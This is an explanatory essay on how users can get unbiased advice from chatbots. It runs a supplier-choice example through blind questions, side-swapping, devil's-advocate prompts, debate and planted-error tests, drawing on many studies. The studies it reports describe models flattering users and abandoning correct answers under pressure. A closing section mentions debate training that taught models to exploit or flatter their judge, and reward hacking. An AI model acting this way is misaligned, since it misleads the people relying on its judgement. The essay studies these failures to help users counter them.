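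Next, she collects the full record: both offers, the draft contracts, the test results and the relevant emails. If she wrote a summary after deciding, she might leave out two late sample deliveries because she no longer considers them important. But the full record can reveal her choice, so she removes the email in which she told the cheaper supplier that she looked forward to working together. Having forty messages from one supplier and three from the other could also hint at her choice, in which case she may do better to include only the formal documents.

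Her question treats the options alike:

> A company that makes bicycle lights needs 20,000 battery packs a year. The files contain offers, draft contracts and test results from Supplier A and Supplier B. Which supplier suits the company better on total cost over two years, defect rate and reliable delivery, or is the evidence too close to call?

Asking "Is Supplier A a good choice?" would be worse, because the answer for Supplier B might also be yes. She can also ask again with the suppliers in the opposite order, in case the model favours whichever comes last.

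Wang, Li and colleagues found in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) that models are more sycophantic when a belief is stated in the first person, regardless of the expertise the user claims, so the founder's question describes the company in the third person. This precaution is minor here because the question contains no belief, but it matters more in a dispute, where "I" shows the model which side the user is on.

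She puts the question in a new conversation, because asking a model to forget which supplier she prefers is a poor substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers when it was given the person's race and gender and when it wasn't.

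With no special instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 from those it gave without seeing the person's race and gender, measured in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes). Asking it to answer as if it didn't know those details increased the difference to 9.24. When the conversation included a version of the case without the details and the model was told to consider only that version, the difference was 7.25. The instructions reduced some average biases between groups, but they didn't recover the answer the model would have given without the information.

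The founder compares the model's answer with her note. If the model recommends the other supplier, she looks for the criterion or document that made the difference. She should decide beforehand what she will do if the model disagrees with her, such as asking the cheaper supplier for its defect records, because people tend to give unwelcome advice too little weight.

### Memory and long conversations

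Many chatbots store facts about the user and add them to the start of later conversations, so a new conversation may still include information from earlier ones. If the founder praised the cheaper supplier last week, the model might receive that preference along with her neutral question.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored beliefs about a user and then asked neutral questions. In 200 such tests, the stored beliefs biased the median model's answers 97.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%. These rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary conversations, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was biased.

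Turning memory off substantially reduced the failures. Including only memories that closely resembled the question also helped, cutting the average failure rate from 88% to 14%. But with this filter, models failed to use a helpful memory properly 97% of the time, up from 20%. That would be a serious flaw in a personal assistant, but it does little harm in a blind consultation, where the user can supply the necessary facts.

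A memory can affect the answer even if it doesn't contain the decision. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Penn State had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

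The table shows how often the models found no fault without context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
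| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The conflicts weren't the students' own, so the models probably didn't learn of any decision about them from the profiles. Knowing something about the person was apparently enough to make three models more lenient. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents. The exact increases are uncertain because there were only ten conflicts, but the models clearly differed.

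Long, unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, with no information about the user, still made Llama 15 points and Gemini 9 points more lenient. Jain told MIT News that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). In a separate test on political topics, models adapted their explanations to the students' views only when they could infer those views from the conversation.

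The founder should therefore turn memory off or use a temporary chat that ignores it. If she has spent the afternoon discussing suppliers with the model, starting a new chat also removes the effect of that long conversation.

### Swapping the sides

Users can't be sure they have removed every clue to their decision from a question, however carefully they word it. In a dispute, they can test for steering by presenting the same case from the other party's viewpoint. Suppose the founder later withholds payment because a delivery was late. She asks about it in two new conversations, first as the buyer and then as the supplier. If the model supports whoever is asking, its first verdict was a response to the viewpoint. If it favours the buyer both times, the viewpoint probably didn't determine the verdict.

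Rewriting a story can accidentally change its facts. Christian and Mazor avoided this by including both parties' accounts in every prompt and swapping only the labels "my side" and "their side". Across 60 disputes, the swap moved GPT-4.1's judgement towards the user by 9.34 on the log-odds scale, about enough to turn 99% certainty for one party into 99% certainty for the other. Telling the model not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user instead.

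The researchers also replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed the resulting verdict to a model whose prompt identified the user's side. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this partly "knowing" sycophancy, but a remaining bias towards the user could produce the same small gap without any such knowledge. A user can avoid the problem by reading the blind verdict directly.

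Results depend on the product as well as the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts, both in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces developers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and 43% in the app, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app.

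The calculation used for *ELEPHANT* gives DeepSeek's "you were not at fault" a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2 through the programming interface and 2.3 in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese cultural background may partly explain the lower rate in the app, but the version in the programming interface has the same background. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the app is more consistent, because a stricter model that sometimes blamed both parties would also clear both less often.

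Most published tests use programming interfaces, so their results may not apply to the chatbot on someone's phone. Users can run the swap themselves in the app they plan to use. In Klem and Peters's test, three attempts in the app gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs, so a single swap is usually informative when the model must give a one-word verdict. Longer answers may vary more.

### What a blind question leaves out

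A user who hides her preferred outcome still selects the facts the model sees. Hiding it wouldn't have corrected the clients' untested stories in the legal consultations that Zhang and colleagues studied. If the founder's files don't mention that the cheaper supplier is close to bankruptcy, the model will miss it whichever side she writes from, and the swap test won't reveal the omission.

Some decisions are also hard to describe neutrally. A person deciding whether to end a marriage can't replace the two people with letters and still convey what matters about them. In other cases the record contains the decision, such as when a surgeon asks about an operation that has already happened. The surgeon could cut the record off at the moment of the decision, which would also prevent the outcome from influencing the model. But that isn't always possible, and even when it is, the model may guess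 the decision from the tests the surgeon ordered.

If the founder withholds her reasons, the model can't find a flaw in them. Suppose her 9% saving leaves out shipping, which would turn it into a loss. A model that prefers the other supplier may alert her to the mistake. But if the model agrees with her choice because of the supplier's delivery record, she will still believe she is saving money.

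### Revealing the reasons second

The founder can get both kinds of check by first asking the model without revealing her decision, saving the answer, and then showing it her reasons. The order matters because the model's answer is no longer independent once her reasons are in the prompt. If the first answer opposes her decision and the second supports it, she needs to know how much weight to give the change.

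Lopez and colleagues tested something close to this. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated doctor argued for a different one. In some cases the model was wrong and the doctor argued for the correct diagnosis, and in others the model was right and the doctor argued for a plausible but wrong one.

The last column of the table applies the results to the earlier worked example, in which a blind objection lowers the user's probability of being right from 70% to 29%. If the model then drops its objection, the user should multiply their odds of being right by the ratio of the rate at which the model accepts correct arguments to the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

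| Model | Gave way to a correct argument | Gave way to a wrong argument | User's probability after the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 30% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 43% |

When GPT-4o withdraws an objection, the user learns almost nothing. Even with the best of these four models, the user ends up slightly less confident than before the consultation, so a withdrawn objection is much weaker support than agreement from the start. An objection that the model maintains after the user argues their case can be very informative. If GPT-5 without reasoning still disagreed at that point, the probability that the user was right would fall to about 9%.

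These figures are only a guide, because the models had already seen an expert's list containing the correct diagnosis, and the wrong arguments in the table were the most plausible ones the researchers used. The effect of giving reasons also varied by model. When the doctor gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis instead of merely asserting it, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often (45.7% versus 16.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often (42.9% versus 73.9%).

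Presenting the reasons as uncertain can also help. Misleading reasoning reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the doctor wasn't confident eliminated this drop, and the model still benefited from good reasoning. The founder can therefore present her reasons as a draft that may contain mistakes, even if she feels sure of them.

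Repeating this second stage may show which suggestions the model has copied. Lopez and colleagues gave models misleading reasoning that included next steps that could have killed the patient. On average, models repeated 32.1% of those steps in at least one of 20 attempts, but only 5.3% in more than half of the attempts. Keeping only the suggestions that appeared in most attempts would have removed most of the dangerous steps, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones. Some models copied dangerous steps consistently, so repetition wouldn't have protected their users.

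For the founder, the most useful result of the second stage may be a specific correction. If the model's reply points out that her 9% saving leaves out shipping, she can check the offer herself, so she doesn't need to know whether the reply was biased toward pleasing her.

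## Asking the model to disagree

A user who has already told the model their decision, or who can't describe it neutrally, can still ask the model to argue against it, for instance by typing "Play devil's advocate". The model will produce objections whatever the decision was, so the fact that it objected is not evidence that the decision is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people consult a model told to disagree about a yes-or-no question, and 700 of them are right. The model objects to all 1,000, whether they are right or wrong, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, and each user is still 70% likely to be right after hearing it. If all 1,000 switched their answers, only the 300 who had been wrong would end up right.

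These objections are assigned dissent, which a model produces because someone told it to object. Genuine disagreement is more likely when the user is wrong than when they are right. The blind model in the earlier example disagrees genuinely, since it objects to 85% of wrong decisions and 15% of right ones, but telling it to object raises both figures to 100%.

### What the objections contain

A model's objections can still be informative when it was told to object. Suppose a user has a 70% chance of being right, and a model told to attack decisions finds a serious flaw, one the user can confirm, in 60% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. If the model finds such a flaw, the user's probability of being right falls to 44%. If it finds only minor drawbacks, the probability rises to 82%, because a determined search that finds no serious flaw is some evidence for the decision.

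Every option has drawbacks, so an objection matters only if the alternatives don't share it. The founder who chose the cheaper battery supplier could ask for the strongest case against each supplier, in separate conversations. Late samples are a weak reason to reject the cheaper one if the other was late too. Pradhan and colleagues found that models can argue either side at nearly full strength, so she should compare facts she can check and ignore how forcefully the model writes.

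People find it hard to judge an opposing case when it is the only one they hear. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Participants gave an answer, then questioned a GPT-4o adviser that argued for an assigned answer and cited sources. When the adviser opposed them, participants who had been wrong switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time, but those who had been right abandoned it 50.7% of the time. They could therefore tell good objections from bad ones somewhat, but accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because more of them had started out right than wrong.

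At those switching rates, an assigned opponent helps only people who are right less than about 60% of the time. Users who start out right 70% of the time would end up right about 57% of the time. But the rates varied between groups. Accuracy fell among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 and rose among sceptics.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints, and abolished the traditional role in 1983. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that such role-playing works. She describes an experiment on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants, who believed they were in groups of four, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low award. The researchers had scripted the other members'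 messages, and in some groups one member argued for a high award. That member's arguments were the same whether participants were told that they were the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for them.

Participants who had faced a real dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their own position. A second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe what she was arguing. People who faced the real dissenter proposed more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the devil's advocates.

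Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part, partly because they can't change that person's mind. If so, a user who types "argue against me" may discount the reply because they asked for it. But the experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether decisions were correct, and other research is more favourable. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which devil's advocates improved groups' decisions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

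People can also produce the objections themselves. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), experts' estimates moved less towards an anchor when they listed arguments against it.

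One plausible reason is that "be fair" doesn't give people anything specific to do, and most think they already are. Someone who writes their own objections also can't dismiss them as somebody else's performance. It therefore makes sense for users to list their own objections before reading the model's.

### Listing objections or arguing every option

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared a devil's advocate with two other kinds of adviser. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics, which people could do with about 80% accuracy on their own. After each first answer, a program either recommended a category, showed evidence for and against every category, or showed only evidence against the participant's choice. This last version, the devil's advocate, objected even when the program agreed with the participant. The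 program was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others, and participants knew which they had.

People did best with the better program when it simply recommended an answer, and with the worse one when it set out the evidence for every option, although only the advantage over the devil's advocate was clearly more than chance. The devil's advocate never did best, but the programs were older text classifiers that highlighted words, so a language model's written objections might work better. Even then, the user couldn't tell from a devil's advocate's objections whether the adviser agreed with them.

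A prompt that asks for the case for and against each option also withholds the verdict, but it gives the user something to compare. However, it can make unequal options look equal. If the founder asks for five points against each supplier, she will get five against each, even if only one has a disqualifying problem. She can reduce this risk by asking the model to rank the objections by seriousness and leave out any that wouldn't change the choice.

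Groups have had more success with AI critics, though not always because of the criticism. Chiang and colleagues had groups predict whether defendants would reoffend, with help from a flawed prediction program. A GPT-3.5 devil's advocate that challenged the group's majority had no significant effect on how well groups judged when to rely on the program. One that challenged the program's prediction and replied to the group's arguments did improve that judgment. Someone who got their decision from one model might therefore ask a second model to challenge the first model's recommendation.

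*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose among job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without help.

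The researchers didn't test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and prompts. Groups with help were much more likely to reach a unanimous choice of any kind, and only unanimous groups could count as correct. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from settling disagreements rather than correcting errors. A person deciding alone also has no colleagues whose private information a model could draw out.

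These studies all used tasks with a checkable answer, which *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) identifies as a limitation of research on AI devil's advocates. The studies are therefore weaker evidence about decisions such as whether to change careers.

### Imagining that the decision has failed

In a premortem, an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. The founder might write, "It is a year from now, and switching to Supplier A has gone badly. What happened?" The exercise resembles considering the opposite, since it makes people think through a future in which they were wrong. It may also identify more specific risks than a request for criticism, because explaining a failure involves describing its cause and the sequence of events.

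That resemblance is only indirect evidence that the prompt works with a language model. The prompt could fail because it assumes that the supplier failed. A model can write a convincing account of how any supplier went wrong, so a convincing story is poor evidence that the failure is likely. The founder should use the story as a list of risks to check, and ask for a similar story about the supplier she rejected.

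### Treating the conclusion as one hypothesis among several

A user can instead ask the model to list several possible answers, including the user's own, and to look for evidence that would distinguish them. Unlike a devil's advocate, the model can then agree with the user.

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, built a system that diagnoses technical faults without assuming the user's explanation is right. If a user writes that a pump hums but doesn't start and that they suspect a faulty valve, the system treats the hum as an observation and the faulty valve as a guess. It questions the user, keeps a list of possible causes and adjusts its estimate of how plausible each one is. It also identifies what finding would count against the leading cause and asks the user about it.

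The researchers tested the system on 100 solved cases from technical forums. Its diagnoses scored 79.2 out of 100 on average. The same underlying model scored 67.3 when it answered directly and 72.8 when it reasoned and asked questions without the system's structure. Removing the search for contrary evidence lowered the system's score to 74.0. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the diagnoses, played the user and marked the results, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, but the margin of error leaves some doubt about the system's lead over the version that reasoned and asked questions.

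In ten cases, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess by the user. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system chose the user's wrong cause twice. They didn't test the simpler methods with the same guesses, so it isn't clear that the structure protects against a user's mistakes better than an ordinary conversation.

The method can also find the right answer and then fail to select it. The best cause on the system's list scored 89.2 on average, ten points above the cause it selected. This is a reason for a user to read the whole list and ask what observation would separate the top two candidates.

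### Asking for several estimates

When the decision is a number, a user can ask for several estimates instead of one. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by how likely it was to be right. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

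Asking for several estimates affected errors differently depending on the model. In one test, Jhang told models that an outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for several estimates increased the average error by about 10 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Results with irrelevant anchors also varied by model. On a logarithmic scale, Qwen3 8B's single estimates moved 95% as far as the anchors did, and its averaged estimates moved 34% as far. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure rose from 4% for single estimates to 20% for averaged ones.

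The five estimates aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. A wide range may indicate that the model is unsure, but Jhang did not establish that the spread predicts errors. A range is also risky for someone who already has a figure in mind, because it is more likely than a single estimate to include that figure.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the user decides between them. Both copies have assigned positions, so neither one's disagreement is evidence by itself, but the user can compare their arguments.

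In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and worked better than a single adviser. It was especially good at preserving correct answers. Among participants with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single advocate raised it to only about 50%. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy began below chance. Debate corrected some of these false beliefs, but people who read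 one were still only somewhat more accurate than chance, so it did not make them reliable judges of the subject.

Letting another model make the final judgement is riskier. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance. The success of debate also depends on how well the debaters use evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who judged debates between humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consulting one human. With the AI systems of the time, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consulting one system, partly because the AI debaters quoted less useful evidence.

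### Planting errors to test the adviser

Users can measure how informative a model's objections are by testing it on plans whose quality they already know. The founder could collect 20 purchasing plans that worked out well and copy each one with one serious error added, such as a missing shipping cost or a delivery date after production starts. She would then give the model all 40 plans in random order, each in a new conversation with the same instruction. An objection to a flawed plan is a hit, and an objection to a sound plan is a false alarm. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate shows how many times more likely the model is to object when a plan is flawed.

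The table shows invented results for three instructions. The last two columns apply those results to a user who starts out 70% likely to be right.

| Instruction | Hits (of 20) | Named the planted error (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Probability after an objection | Probability after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Argue against this plan." | 20 | 16 | 20 | 70% | Never approves |
| "I've chosen this plan. Is it sound?" | 4 | 3 | 1 | 37% | 73% |
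| "Is this plan sound, or does it contain a serious error?" | 15 | 14 | 4 | 38% | 88% |

The verdict under the first instruction is useless, but the objections include the planted error in 16 of the 20 flawed plans, more than under either of the other instructions. The first instruction suits someone who has time to check every objection, including those to sound plans. Objections are about equally informative under the second and third instructions, but approval is much more informative under the third because the model misses fewer errors.

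The founder should record whether the model identifies the planted error, the missing shipping cost, because an objection to the payment terms doesn't show that the model found it. She can also measure how often the model yields by adding "I've decided to go ahead" to the third instruction. If the model then identifies the error 6 times instead of 15, it has dropped 60% of its justified objections.

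A small test gives only a rough estimate. A model that catches 15 errors out of 20 could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The founder can also plant only errors she can think of, which are probably not the ones she makes without noticing. Some of her supposedly sound plans may have succeeded by luck, so she should check an apparent false alarm before counting it against the model. The test is still useful for comparing instructions, because she tries each one on the same plans.

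### What developers can change

Developers can make genuine disagreement the default, so that users don't have to ask for it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the model was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without the instruction. The model could still agree with users who were right, because the instruction didn't tell it to object to everything.

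Such instructions can overcorrect and bias a model against the user, as Christian and Mazor's did with GPT-4.1. Developers therefore need to measure how often the model raises false alarms as well as how often it catches real errors. They could run the planted-error test on thousands of cases, with and without the user's view. A product could also generate one answer before the model receives the user's opinion and another afterward, and show both when they differ.

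Training can change the behaviour more deeply, as Cheng and colleagues showed by training a small model to validate users less. Debate is another possible training method. Carro and colleagues cite research in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. They also cite a study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the judge prefers agreeable answers, debaters could learn to flatter it.

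Users may also come to ignore a model that comments on or challenges every decision. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice over time from an AI that always gave it. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes abstained. However, the AI that always gave advice had disagreed with participants about three times in the first phase, while the AI that sometimes abstained had disagreed once, so annoyance at the disagreement may explain part of the difference.

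### Whether people accept a model that disagrees

Users tend to like disagreement less than its accuracy would justify. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of the model and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and satisfying than the default and two sycophantic versions. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, so a developer may gain little approval by adding more flattery.

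In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. Some of those who chose the sycophantic AI may have wanted company more than a check on a decision.

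People seem more willing to hear a different conclusion when the argument for it starts from what they care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. Participants most often (40% of the time) wanted to consult the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. Such an adviser might tell someone devoted to their family to take a promotion because the money would support their children. The participants hadn't necessarily made up their minds beforehand, so the result may not hold for people who have.

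Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether a critic helped. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, groups with an interactive critic that challenged the AI's prediction performed best but rated their own performance lowest, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have removed the most useful version.

People may also welcome an adviser's disagreement without acting on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten sets of decisions in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and found that people seldom changed their minds when it correctly opposed them. Results were better when the person and the AI answered independently and a second person settled any disagreement without relying on the AI's advice. These tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's answer as advice, but they were more accurate overall because they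 sided with the AI more often when it was right. If the model recommends the other supplier, the founder could give the same files to a colleague who hasn't heard either opinion.
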